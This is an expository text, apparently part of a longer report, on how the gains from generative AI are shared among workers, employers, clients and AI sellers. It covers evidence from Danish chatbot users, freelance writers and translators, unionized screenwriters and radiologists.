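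If firms train fewer people, the effect on rents will take years to appear. A shortage of experienced lawyers in the 2030s would raise the scarcity rents of those who entered the profession before hiring slowed, provided AI couldn't do their work by then. Each firm has little incentive to prevent the shortage, because rivals can hire away the people it trains.

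## Workers who use chatbots in Denmark

Most of the American evidence shows which jobs AI could affect, but not which workers use it. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) asked Danish workers directly and matched their answers to official pay records. Two years after ChatGPT's release, the pay of workers who used chatbots had not changed relative to that of similar workers who didn't. The estimates rule out an average change of more than 2 percent. Users said they were saving about 3 percent of their working time, so if employers could sell what workers did with that time, at least part of its value went to someone other than the workers.

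### Matching a survey to pay records

In late 2023 and again in late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard invited 115,000 workers to take a survey about chatbots, and about 25,000 completed each round. The workers came from 11 occupations: teaching, journalism, law, accounting, marketing, HR, financial advice, software development, office administration, customer support and IT support. Each occupation includes at least one task that a chatbot alone could do in half the time, according to Eloundou and colleagues' scores. Tax records supplied each person's monthly earnings, hours and occupation through December 2024.

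Humlum and Vestergaard used a difference-in-differences design, comparing chatbot users with non-users in the same occupation before and after November 2022. They also compared workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with workplaces that didn't. Similar employers often made different choices, and within an occupation, a firm's age, size, productivity and ownership explained only 1.3 percent of the variation in whether it encouraged chatbot use.

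Denmark is a good place to look for early effects of AI, because hiring and firing are cheap and the technology has spread quickly. *Prompting Change* (2026), by the Danish central bank economists Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, reports that 41 percent of Danish firms use AI, the highest share in the European Union.

### Time saved and new work

By late 2024, 43 percent of the surveyed workers had an employer that encouraged chatbot use, and 6 percent had one that banned it. Where employers took no initiative, about 41 percent of workers had used a chatbot for work and 7 percent used one daily. Where employers encouraged use and also provided training and a company chatbot, 93 percent had used one for work and 28 percent used one daily.

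Humlum and Vestergaard calculated time savings by combining how often people used chatbots with how many minutes they said they saved on those days. Saving 37.5 minutes of an eight-hour day amounts to 7.8 percent of work time if it happens every day and 1.6 percent if it happens once a week. The average saving was 3 percent, ranging from 0.7 percent for teachers to 6.1 percent for marketing professionals.

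The gain in Denmark was far below the 14 percent gain in the American call center, partly because people used chatbots less. In an earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard found that the typical user used a chatbot only every third or fourth day.

Among users who saved time, 85 percent spent some of it on other tasks and 29 percent did more of the same work. Only 7 percent took more breaks, and 6 percent had more leisure.

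Some of the other tasks exist because of AI. About 8 percent of users whose employers took no initiative had new tasks, compared with roughly 17 percent of those whose employers did. Over a third of the new AI-related work was checking chatbots' output or making sure their use followed the rules. One in ten teachers who had never used chatbots also had extra work because of them, mostly monitoring students' use.

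### No change in earnings or hours

Chatbot users earned about 9 percent more than similar non-users if their employer encouraged chatbots, and 4 percent more if it didn't. These gaps were already that large before ChatGPT existed and didn't grow afterward. This suggests that the pay premium for AI skills in the American profile data may also reflect who takes up the tools more than the tools' effect on pay.

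Earnings didn't change detectably even for daily users, for people who saved more than an hour on the days they used a chatbot, or for people with new AI-related tasks. Estimates for single occupations are much less precise, but none shows a clear effect. 97.7 percent of users said chatbots had not affected their earnings.

Total hours at workplaces that encouraged chatbots also stayed in line with those at other workplaces, to within 2 percent. Employment of young workers weakened in several exposed occupations in Denmark, as it did in the United States, but workplaces that encouraged chatbots explain little of this. The share of 22- to 25-year-olds in the 11 occupations fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. Allowing for the margin of error, these workplaces account for at most about 0.14 points of that drop.

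### Faster earnings growth after a change of occupation

Chatbot users were somewhat more likely than non-users to have moved into a new occupation since ChatGPT's release. The link was strongest for moves into IT support and, less clearly, office work, neither of which requires formal credentials. There was no link for moves into teaching or accounting, which require years of prior education. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that chatbots may supply expertise that newcomers lack, which would fit Hosseini and Lichtinger's argument about lower entry barriers. Another possible explanation is that people who have just changed occupation find chatbots especially useful.

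Earnings of chatbot users who switched occupations grew 12 percentage points faster over two years than those of all Danish workers who had a job at the start and end of that period. This is a poor estimate of the effect of chatbots, because most of the comparison group presumably stayed in the same occupation. People often switch because the new job pays better, so a fairer comparison would be with switchers who didn't use chatbots.

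The survey also reached only people who were working in one of the 11 occupations in mid-2024. It could include a shop assistant who had moved into IT support, but not a journalist who had left for a warehouse job. Large losses that the survey missed are less likely, though, because a separate check found that people who had joined their workplace before ChatGPT's release didn't lose hours if their employer encouraged chatbots, whether or not they later left.

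### How much of a 3 percent gain reaches pay

Pass-through is the fraction of a productivity gain that reaches workers as higher pay. Economists often calculate it from percentages, so if productivity rises 3 percent and pay rises 1.5 percent, pass-through is one half.

Suppose an accountant brings in 600,000 kroner a year for her firm and is paid 500,000, which leaves the firm 100,000. A chatbot saves her 3 percent of her time, and she uses that time to do about 3 percent more work at the same price, which brings in about 18,000 kroner more a year.

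| Pass-through | Output | Pay | Firm's profit | Worker's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chatbot | 600,000 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 83.3% |
| One tenth | 618,000 | 501,500 (+0.3%) | 116,500 (+16.5%) | 81.1% |
| One half | 618,000 | 507,500 (+1.5%) | 110,500 (+10.5%) | 82.1% |
| All | 618,000 | 515,000 (+3%) | 103,000 (+3%) | 83.3% |

With full pass-through, pay and profit both grow by 3 percent, so the firm still gains 3,000 kroner and the accountant's share of output doesn't change. With less than full pass-through, her share falls even if her pay rises. If the chatbot costs 2,000 kroner a year, the firm pays the AI seller out of its profit.

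If chatbot users had received all of a 3 percent gain, their pay would have risen by 3 percent, and the pay records rule out a rise that large. They don't rule out a rise of 1.5 percent, so users may have received half the gain. The 2025 version of the paper, with data to June 2024, had a tighter limit of 1 percent, which would rule out half the gain but not a quarter.

In that version, Humlum and Vestergaard also estimated pass-through from workers' own reports of time saved and changes in pay. They found only 3 to 7 percent, or 540 to 1,260 of the accountant's 18,000 kroner. They advise caution because the pay records aren't precise enough to confirm such a small effect.

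Workers also receive only a small share of productivity gains that don't come from AI. Humlum and Vestergaard cite earlier research in which 5 to 15 percent of a firm's productivity gain reached its workers. A Swedish study they cite found 10 percent for gains across a firm and 26 percent for gains specific to one worker. Even at 26 percent, a 3 percent gain raises pay by only 0.8 percent, too little for the Danish study to detect. If employers shared the gains from chatbots about as they share other gains, the study would therefore be expected to find no raise.

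Self-taught chatbot users didn't get a detectable raise either, which is a puzzle for the simplest theory of wages. In a fully competitive market, a worker who taught herself to use ChatGPT could take that skill to a rival, so her employer would have to pay her for it. The firm would keep only the gain from its own chatbot, which she couldn't take with her. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that workers are badly placed to bargain over a tool their employer hasn't endorsed. The time saved may also be worth little until the employer reorganizes the work.

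### Where the gain could have gone

The accountant's saved time yields the 18,000 kroner only if she spends it on work that a client pays for. Few users reported more breaks or leisure, though people may be reluctant to admit it in a survey. An easier day also benefits workers, and some may accept it instead of a raise.

Clients may also gain from chatbots through better work. In the 2024 survey, 53 percent of users said that chatbots improved the quality of their work, though the workers' own opinion is the only evidence on quality. If an accountant writes a better report for the same fee, her client gains, but her pay and the firm's profit don't change.

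The study has no data on prices. If competing firms all cut their fees by 3 percent, the accountant would do more work for the same revenue, and customers would get the whole gain. The study can't measure profits either, because the firms' accounts available to Humlum and Vestergaard end in 2022. It isn't known whether workplaces that encouraged chatbots earned any extra revenue. If they did, their staff probably didn't get much of it, because wage bills didn't grow faster there than at other workplaces.

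The gain may also be smaller than workers think. Humlum and Vestergaard cite research on Microsoft's Copilot assistant suggesting that people overstate the time it saves them.

Unchanged earnings are therefore weak evidence that owners gained, but better evidence that using a chatbot didn't reduce Danish professionals' existing pay, at least through 2024. Owners may have received most of any new income while workers kept the pay they already had, as in the American industries that Makridis and Johnston studied.

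### Why American studies found falling pay

The American wage studies compare exposed occupations with less exposed ones, while the Danish study compares chatbot users with non-users in the same occupation. If AI lowered every developer's pay by 5 percent, users and non-users would lose equally and the Danish estimate would be zero. This could happen if employers can threaten to replace a developer with AI whether or not she uses it.

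Humlum and Vestergaard argue that any such general effect was small. The 11 occupations kept a steady share of about 20 percent of all Danish earnings, and 99.5 percent of non-users said chatbots hadn't affected their pay. Both checks are rough, because a 5 percent pay cut in these occupations would only lower their share from 20 percent to about 19.2 percent, and a worker can't easily tell what raise she would have had without AI. They also use a theoretical model in which non-users are affected only if users' own pay or employment changes. The model assumes a competitive labor market, so it leaves out the possibility that AI weakens workers' bargaining position.

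The Danish pay estimates mostly cover people who already had jobs, because new graduates rarely have a 2022 salary for comparison. In the United States, starting wages fell most, and much of that fall came after December 2024, when the Danish data end.

Danish wage setting probably explains less. Collective agreements cover 81 percent of Danish workers, but many agreements leave actual pay to be negotiated at the firm. That is the case for nearly all software developers under these agreements, while nearly all teachers under them have centrally set pay. Neither group's earnings changed detectably, so rigid agreements can't be the whole explanation.

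Some workers can also lose pay even when the average effect is zero. Aarhus University's *AI and Its Impact on Jobs, Skill Requirements, and Wages* reports that AI is associated with lower pay for employees whose work changed significantly while they stayed in the same position. Humlum and Vestergaard found no such loss among chatbot users with new AI-related tasks.

### Less hiring at small firms by 2025

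In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) extended the Danish evidence by almost a year. They identified firms that first used AI in 2023 and projected each firm's employment from its growth in 2021 and 2022. By late 2025, employment at these firms had fallen about 11 percent further below projections than at firms that reported no AI use. They found no effect on wages.

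The whole gap came from firms with the equivalent of fewer than 100 full-time workers, where employment was about 15 percent below trend. These firms hired fewer people rather than laying staff off. Across all the adopting firms, employment was 25 percent below trend in the occupations most exposed to AI and 7 percent below in others, and it fell most among young graduates.

Bonin and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap, since a firm may adopt AI and slow its hiring as parts of the same plan. Two years of growth just after the pandemic are also a weak basis for projecting to 2025. And 15 percent is much more than the 3 percent of working time that users said they were saving in 2024, so either AI had become far more useful by 2025 or much of the gap has another cause.

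Timing doesn't fully explain why the two Danish studies disagree. The central bank found a gap of about 6 percent after only two years, while Humlum and Vestergaard ruled out one larger than 2 percent at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. One possible reason is that the central bank used firms' own reports of using AI, whereas Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers whether their employer encouraged chatbots.

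If AI did cause the slower hiring, existing staff kept their pay while firms saved the salaries of people they didn't hire. It isn't clear that the savings became profit, because about half of adopting firms said AI had not yet been profitable. Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026) reports no clear sign of an effect on total Danish employment. Signe Krogstrup, one of the central bank's governors, took this to mean that people who might have joined these firms had found work elsewhere. If those jobs pay less, these people have lost a rent that doesn't appear in the adopting firms' wage records.

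## Freelance writers and translators compared with unionized screenwriters

Most of the Danish chatbot users had an employer who kept paying them even if AI could do part of their work. A freelance writer has to win every job separately, so a client who prefers a chatbot can just stop hiring her. American screenwriters also move from project to project, but their union negotiates minimum pay and AI rules for all of them.

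Freelancers lost writing and translation work after ChatGPT's release, and their clients probably got most of the benefit. The screenwriters' contract protects the price of a script but not the number of scripts studios order.

### Fewer jobs for freelancers

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, studied about 80,000 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace for short remote jobs. They compared writers, editors and proofreaders with freelancers in less affected occupations through April 2023. After ChatGPT's release, the writers' monthly jobs fell 2 percent and their earnings fell 5.2 percent relative to the others. Designers and illustrators had almost identical losses after AI image generators came out in 2022.

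The 2 percent figure probably understates the loss of work. A writer's chance of starting any new job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points, or about a tenth. The data also exclude anyone who had closed their account by April 2023.

Freelancers with a "Top Rated" badge or high past earnings lost at least as much as others, and some estimates suggest they lost more. AI may have helped weaker writers catch up, as the assistant did in the call center. The best freelancers also kept charging higher prices than others after a cheap substitute appeared.

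Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023), in *AI and Jobs*, found a similar pattern among translators on a platform that serves more than 180 countries. By October 2023, translators were getting 9 percent fewer translation jobs and earning about 30 percent less from them than would be expected from a comparison group of construction designers. Experienced translators lost about 14 percent of their jobs and less experienced ones about 4 percent. Web developers, however, got 6 percent more jobs and earned 66 percent more.

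The earnings figures are hard to believe. The same method implies that ChatGPT raised photographers' earnings by 177 percent. Freelancers in the raw data had no job in their main field in about four out of five months, and percentages calculated from logarithms depend heavily on how the analysis treats months with zero earnings. The direction of the results is more credible. Of the 13 occupations studied, only writing, translation, and language tutoring and interpretation lost jobs.

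*Winners and losers of generative AI* (Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues, 2025) sorted more than 3 million job postings by whether a non-expert with a chatbot could do the work about as well as a freelancer. Postings for work that a non-expert could do this way fell 24 percent relative to postings for work that chatbots barely affected. The latter grew 17 percent, so the actual decline was about 11 percent (1.17 × 0.76 = 0.89). Almost all of the decline was in jobs lasting three weeks or less. Within work that still needed an expert, demand fell for novices, much as it did in the American payroll data.

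The decline in freelance writing jobs has continued. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) reports that content-writing posts on Upwork fell more than twice as fast as posts overall between early 2023 and early 2025. Their share of all posts then fell from about 1.8 percent to 1.3 percent by early 2026. The researchers work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both have an interest in how people see AI's effect on freelancers.

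### How AI can help freelancers and then hurt them

Qiao and colleagues explain the contrast between translators and web developers with a model of competing freelancers. AI does a fraction *a* of each job for free, which cuts a freelancer's cost per job from *c* to (1 − *a*)*c*. But as AI improves, more clients do the work themselves, so the most that any client would pay a freelancer, *S*, falls. With *n* freelancers:

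jobs per freelancer = (*S* − (1 − *a*)*c*) / (*b*(*n* + 1))

Here *b* is how much the price drops when freelancers offer one more job. Better AI helps freelancers as long as it lowers their costs by more than it lowers *S*. Qiao and colleagues call the point where this stops being true the inflection point, and each improvement beyond it hurts freelancers.

The table uses invented numbers for nine freelancers, with *b* equal to 1.

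| | No AI | AI does half the job | AI does the whole job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most a client would pay (*S*) | 100 | 85 | 30 |
| Freelancer's cost per job | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| Market price | 64 | 35.5 | 3 |
| Jobs per freelancer | 4 | 5.5 | 3 |
| Profit per freelancer | 16 | 30.25 | 9 |

In the second column, the price falls by almost half even though freelancers' profits nearly double. Competition passes most of the cost saving on to clients whether AI helps or hurts freelancers.

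To test the idea, Qiao and colleagues looked at what happened after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Four occupations that had gained from the first version of ChatGPT, including contract law and financial planning, then lost some jobs, and no occupation moved from losses to gains. This is weak support, because none of the four declines was statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

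Web developers may have passed their own inflection point since then. Chin and colleagues found that web development's share of Upwork postings fell by 2 percentage points between early 2025 and early 2026, more than any other category's. Mobile development's share rose by slightly more than that, so part of the decline may come from clients switching to mobile projects.

### Who gained when clients stopped hiring

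Suppose a business owner pays $100 for a blog post. The platform keeps $10, and the writer gets $90 for three hours of work. She could have earned $60 in those hours elsewhere, so her rent on the job is $30. If the owner instead writes the post with a free chatbot, he spends half an hour of his time, worth $25.

The client saves $75. Of that, $30 is the writer's lost rent, $10 is the platform's lost fee, and $35 is a real saving, because $25 of his time has replaced $60 of hers. The AI seller earns nothing from a free chatbot and only a little from a cheap subscription. If other writers are losing clients too, the writer may not find $60 of other work, in which case she loses more than $30.

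Hui and colleagues also conclude that employers are better placed than workers to benefit, at least in the short run. Many clients are businesses, but none of the platform studies has data on whether those businesses kept the savings as profit.

Clients who still hire may also be paying less. Teutloff and colleagues estimate that budgets for the affected work fell by 12 percent, with a margin of error from no change to a fall of about 23 percent, though they conclude that budgets held steady. The loss of short jobs, which are presumably cheaper, should have raised the average budget, so budgets for the same job may have fallen by more. Applicants per posting also rose by 22 percent, which weakens freelancers' bargaining position.

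Platforms earn fees on completed jobs, so they tend to lose income when freelancers do. Upwork's revenue was $689 million in 2023, and Hui and colleagues calculate that it would lose about $34 million a year if the 5.2 percent fall spread to every occupation.

New AI work could make up for some of the loss. Chin and colleagues found that fixed budgets for AI-related projects were 52 percent higher than for other projects in the same category and month. But posted hourly rates were only 1.5 percent higher, while freelancers hired by the hour worked 41 percent more hours. Clients are buying more work, but there is little sign that freelancers who know how to use AI earn a scarcity rent.

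### Translators who now correct machines

Translators have lost some jobs entirely, and other jobs have become post-editing, or correcting a machine's translation. According to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, many agencies stopped paying freelancers to translate subtitles from scratch. They now pay much lower rates for post-editing because they expect it to take less time.

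Whether the translator loses depends on how much time she saves. Suppose an agency used to pay $100 for ten hours of subtitling and now pays $50 for correcting a machine translation. If the corrections take six hours, her hourly pay falls from $10 to $8.33. If they take four, it rises to $12.50, but she needs two and a half times as many files to fill her week.

Surveys suggest that many translators are losing out. The 2024 edition of an annual European survey was the first to record an overall fall in both freelancers' workload and their prices. In ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2025* (2025), fewer than half of the freelance translators thought their work was viable in the long term.

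Bowker and Rodrigues (2026), in *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*, surveyed members of Quebec's professional association in late 2025. Many reported lost work and clients who insisted on AI, and 29 percent were thinking of leaving the profession because of AI. Almost all respondents were certified, and about half had more than 20 years of experience. Only members can call themselves certified translators, but clients can still use software instead.

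The survey also found signs of the training problem that Garicano and Rayo describe. Of the 48 respondents who could supervise students, nearly half had become less willing to do so or had stopped.

These surveys can't show how much income translators lost. Only 175 of the Quebec association's roughly 2,750 members completed the questionnaire, and people with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to answer. Translators also aren't uniformly unhappy with their work. *Translators work related quality of life survey report 2025* (2025), a British survey of 381 members of a translators' institute, found moderately high work satisfaction but low scores for control at work and career sustainability.

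### The screenwriters' AI rules

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) negotiates one contract with the main American film and television companies. The WGA credited its 2023 agreement to members' solidarity during a 148-day strike (WGA, 2023). The next contract runs from May 2026 to May 2030. According to the WGA's summary, it keeps all the AI protections from 2023 and adds a rule on licensing scripts for AI training.

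| Rule | How it helps writers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI text doesn't count as a writer's work or as source material, so it can't reduce a writer's credit or minimum pay | A machine draft saves the studio less money | Studios can order fewer scripts |
| Studios can't require writers to use AI, but writers may use it if the studio agrees | Writers keep control over how they work | Studios may still expect faster work |
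| Studios must tell writers if material they supply contains AI text | Writers can claim the pay and credit they are due | Writers may find it hard to check |
| The guild keeps the right to challenge the use of scripts to train AI | Writers keep a possible claim to AI income | The contract sets no payment |
| Since 2026, studios must notify the guild if they license scripts to train a commercial AI system, and the guild can ask to discuss payment | The guild knows when there is money to bargain over | Studios don't have to agree to pay |

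The pay rule works mainly by changing the studio's outside option, which is what it could make without the writer. Suppose a script is worth $200,000 to a studio, the writer could earn $60,000 elsewhere, and they split the joint gain equally. If the studio could generate a draft with AI and hire someone cheaply to fix it, it might make $100,000 without her. The joint gain is then $200,000 − $60,000 − $100,000 = $40,000, and she earns $60,000 + $20,000 = $80,000.

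Now suppose the studio has to pay whoever fixes the draft as if no draft existed, so this alternative earns it only $40,000. The joint gain rises to $100,000, and the original writer earns $110,000. Her bargaining share is still one half, so she earns more only because the studio's alternative is worse.

A strike has the same effect on a larger scale. A studio can usually replace one writer who turns down an offer, but it has far fewer alternatives when the whole guild refuses to work.

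High minimum pay can also put writers out of work. Suppose AI improves until the studio can make $100,000 from a script without hiring a writer. If the minimum is $110,000, hiring the writer leaves the studio only $90,000, so it doesn't hire her. Without a minimum, she could have accepted $80,000 and been hired.

A few of the guild's rules protect the amount of work, though no rule sets how many shows a studio must make. Some shows must employ two writers during production in addition to the head writer, and the 2026 contract extends this requirement to more streaming and pay-television series.

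Screenwriters also receive residuals, payments for the later use of their work. From 2027, the bonus for the most-watched streaming shows rises from 50 to 75 percent of the normal residual. A screenwriter who uses AI to finish a script faster still gets the same residuals, but a freelancer who sells a blog post outright has no claim on what it earns later.

The guild's latest pay increases are smaller than the previous ones. Most minimums rose by 5, 4 and 3.5 percent under the 2023 agreement, according to DLA Piper (2023), a law firm, which compounds to 13 percent over three years. Under the new contract they rise by about 11 percent over four years. But studios also agreed to put an estimated $280 million more into the writers' health fund, which is another form of pay.

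The WGA says the fund needed the money because writing jobs were lost and medical costs rose, and its summary doesn't name AI as a cause of either. Writers lost work while the guild's AI rules were in force, but that isn't evidence that AI caused the loss.

### Payment for training data

Writers may also have a claim against AI companies for using their work to train models, separate from their pay for new work. A novelist could win a large payment for her old books while publishers stop buying new ones, and a screenwriter could keep her pay without receiving anything for training.

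The largest such payment to authors so far came in 2025, when Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate websites. This amounts to about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books before legal fees, and authors often have to share the money with their publishers. Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files. The settlement covers only past conduct and gives the company no licence for future training.

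The $3,000 is mainly compensation for piracy. Before the settlement, Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books could be fair use, which American copyright law allows without permission or payment, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. A company that buys its books might therefore owe authors nothing beyond the cover price.

Another federal judge, Vince Chhabria, was more sympathetic to the argument that AI harms authors by flooding the market with competing books, but he ruled for Meta in June 2025 because the authors suing it hadn't provided enough evidence of that harm. This argument is the closest copyright law comes to protecting a scarcity rent, since the loss comes from new competition rather than from copying itself. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics that its models had memorized and could reproduce. That reasoning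 wouldn't help a writer whose client uses a chatbot to produce something new.

Who gets paid when AI companies use written work also depends on who owns it. The Anthropic settlement covered registered books, so writers received nothing from it for blog posts or product descriptions. Studios usually own the scripts they commission, so licence fees from AI companies go to the studio first. The 2026 contract lets the guild ask for a share of those fees, but the studio can refuse.

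### How much the union explains

The union's clearest effect is on pay for work that starts from a machine's draft. Translation agencies moved freelancers to post-editing and cut their rates, and the freelancers had no contract to prevent it. Screenwriters who rework an AI draft do similar work, but their new contract bars studios from using the draft to reduce their minimum pay. It also raises the minimum for rewriting an entire script, to $57,500 for a high-budget film.

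The type of work probably explains more of the difference in job losses between the two groups than union contracts do. Teutloff and colleagues found no significant fall in freelance demand for fiction writing, editing or scripts for explainer videos, although these freelancers had no union contract. Job posts for "About us" pages fell by 59 percent on the same platform. A studio spending millions on a film also has much more to lose from a weak script than a small business has from a dull web page. But the data end in September 2023, and AI models have improved a lot since then, so fiction and scripts may no longer be as safe.

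Freelancers would also find it hard to copy the guild. Screenwriters work for a fairly small group of studios that have signed the same contract, and the law generally treats these writers as employees, who can bargain together. American antitrust law generally prevents independent contractors from agreeing on prices. Even if it didn't, clients on a global platform could hire someone in another country who hadn't joined the agreement.

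Nobody has yet compared union and nonunion writers doing the same work before and after studios began using AI. Without that comparison, researchers can't tell how much the guild's rules have raised screenwriters' pay, or whether screenwriters have lost any commissions because of the rules.

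## Radiologists, lawyers and accountants

Screenwriters had to strike for their AI rules, but doctors, lawyers and auditors already have legal protection. Licensing rules limit who may do their work, and other rules limit who may own their firms. The ownership limits mean outside investors can't easily collect the money AI saves.

Both protections cover some members of the profession better than others. A licence mainly protects the person who signs the scan report, the court filing or the audit opinion. AI can often legally take over the work that colleagues used to do before that signature.

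### What AI can do with a mammogram

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, or breast X-ray. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this double reading or to screening with AI. The AI sent some scans to one radiologist and others to two, and helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

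Screening with AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it. The false-alarm rate was the same in both groups. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 percent less common with AI, though that difference could be due to chance.

The AI also cut radiologists' screen-reading workload by 44 percent, according to interim results from 2023 reported in ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). Double reading of 100 mammograms takes 200 readings, so a 44 percent cut leaves 112. If a radiologist still looked at every scan, about 88 of the 100 had only one reader.

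AI replaced most of the work of the second radiologist to read each mammogram, but none of the first radiologist's. American radiologists can't expect the same reduction in work, because usually only one of them reads each mammogram.

Replacing the only reader with AI is a harder test. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared AI with the first human reader on about 116,000 cases from five screening services. The AI found 9.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.5 for the human reader, but it would also have called back 65 women per 1,000 for more tests, compared with 55. Examining the extra ten women would offset part of the saving.

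In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced a European certification that lets its AI system report certain mammograms as normal without a radiologist's review, according to TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist's Review* (2026). The certification permits Vara to sell the system but doesn't show how much radiologist time clinics will save.

In other parts of radiology, some tools may add work. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's center for AI in medical imaging, says in *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) that detection software can slow radiologists down because they have to check every finding it flags. In *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (Issue Number One, 2026), radiologist Andrew Moriarity compares today's medical AI to early self-driving cars, which needed more people to run them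 than ordinary cars did.

### Radiologists' pay is still rising

American radiologists earned an average of $609,684 in 2025, up 6.6 percent in a year, while pay for all physicians rose 2 percent. These figures come from a survey of nearly 23,000 physicians by the professional network Doximity, described in AuntMinnie's *Interventional radiology tops compensation growth in 2025*. A smaller Medscape survey, which included only about 177 radiologists, put the average at $571,000 and the rise at about 9 percent, as Stempniak reports in *Radiologists earning an average of $571,000, up 9% year over year*.

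Employers are advertising still higher pay. The job site RadBoard analyzed 4,333 radiology listings from the first quarter of 2026 and found an average maximum salary of $672,000, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist job listing analysis reveals employer patterns*. That figure averages the top of each advertised range, so it overstates what new hires will earn. Vacancies are also slow to fill, taking a median of 188 days, according to a recruiters' association cited by Medicus, a staffing company that profits from shortages.

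The supply of radiologists has barely kept up with the population and is still about 11 for every 100,000 Americans. Training positions rose by 33 percent between 2010 and 2025, but the number of practicing radiologists rose by only 12 percent, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*.

Researchers disagree about whether demand has outgrown that supply. The Harvard economist David Cutler argues that lower use of imaging has helped limit any shortage (Radiology Business, *Harvard economist claims imaging volumes are falling, blunting need for more radiologists*). He relied partly on a study whose data end in 2016. Neiman Health Policy Institute's *New Commentary Challenges Outdated Claims About Imaging Use and the Radiologist Workforce* (2026) replies that CT and MRI use by Medicare patients has risen substantially since then, that radiologists'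 workload has reached record highs, and that patients wait longer for results.

The institute is an offshoot of the radiologists' professional association, so it has an interest in the answer. But its data are newer, one of the older study's coauthors agrees with it, and rising pay and slow recruitment both fit a shortage.

So far, radiologists have kept their scarcity rents, although their pay might have risen even faster without AI. Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026) describes a vendor's finding that hospitals are buying AI to handle more scans rather than to replace radiologists. If the extra capacity ends the shortage, radiologists will lose bargaining power even without layoffs.

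### Who gets the saving from a faster scan

American radiologists can't simply set a price. Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, assigns each service a number of relative value units for the doctor's work, the practice's costs and malpractice insurance. It then multiplies:

payment = relative value units × conversion factor

Medicare adjusts its payments for local costs. According to CMS's *Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule* (2026), Medicare can also pay separately for a professional part, which the doctor bills for interpreting a scan, and a technical part, which often goes to the imaging center that supplies the equipment.

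Suppose a radiologist reads 10,000 scans a year for $60 each. AI lets her read 12,000 and costs $3 a scan. If she owns her practice, her income rises from $600,000 to $684,000, ignoring her other costs. If she works for a hospital on a fixed salary, the hospital gets the extra $84,000. The table also shows what happens if insurers cut the fee by 10 percent. Its last column compares what insurers spend with what they would have spent on the same scans at the old fee.

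| Case | Radiologist | Hospital | AI seller | Insurers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owns practice, uses AI | +$84,000 | 0 | +$36,000 | 0 |
| Salaried, hospital uses AI | 0 | +$84,000 | +$36,000 | 0 |
| Owns practice, uses AI, fee falls to $54 | +$12,000 | 0 | +$36,000 | +$72,000 |
| Owns practice, no AI, fee falls to $54 | −$60,000 | 0 | 0 | +$60,000 |

Salaried radiologists have become more common as doctors have sold their practices. But while hospitals are short of radiologists, a salaried one can ask for part of the $84,000 because she could get a good job elsewhere.

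Medicare has already begun to cut fees on the assumption that doctors are getting faster. In 2026 it took 2.5 percent off the work units for most services it doesn't price by time, including the reading of scans. According to Nicola and Nicola, two radiologists writing for the American College of Radiology, Medicare justified this "efficiency adjustment" by citing better workflows and new technology. The cut applies whether or not a particular radiologist has become faster.

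The adjustment is small for now. Medicare raised the conversion factor by about 3.3 percent in the same year, which more than offset the 2.5 percent cut. For 2027 the conversion factor falls by about 2.3 percent, according to Blake (2026) in *New Medicare rule will cut pay for doctors*. These changes leave the payment for a radiologist's work about 1.6 percent below its 2025 level, before inflation. The 2027 fall mostly reflects the end of a one-year increase that Congress had granted, so it has little to do with AI.

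The adjustment could matter more over time because Medicare plans to repeat it every three years, based on a measure of productivity, according to AuntMinnie's *Medicare updates 2026*. Four cuts of 2.5 percent would reduce the work units by almost 10 percent by 2035. In the summer of 2026, Medicare also proposed applying the adjustment to some new and revised services, according to the Society of Interventional Radiology's summary of the proposal. Radiologists keep the difference if AI makes them faster than these cuts assume, and lose income if it doesn't.

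Payment rules affect AI sellers too. Medicare will pay hospitals up to $137.53 extra per case for using one AI tool that flags urgent findings on CT scans, according to the American College of Radiology. The hospital receives the money, but the seller can take it into account when setting its price. Most tools bring no extra payment. The college told the government that clinicians have little incentive to use AI without it, as Radiology Business' *American College of Radiology urges HHS to address 'unsustainable' AI payment policy* reports.

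Radiologists paid per scan could lose income if AI clears the easy scans alone. Suppose a radiologist spends half of each hour reading 15 easy scans and the other half reading five hard ones. At $40 a scan, she brings in $800 an hour. If AI clears the easy scans, she can read ten hard ones an hour but brings in only $400. In Autor and Thompson's theory, losing easy tasks raises an expert's pay, but that can't happen here until insurers raise the fee for hard scans. In Diagnostic Imaging's *Could Autonomous AI Lead to 'Dramatic Shifts in Compensation' for Breast Radiologists?* (2026), the radiologist Wendie Berg warns that the combination of AI that works alone and pay that depends on volume could change pay sharply.

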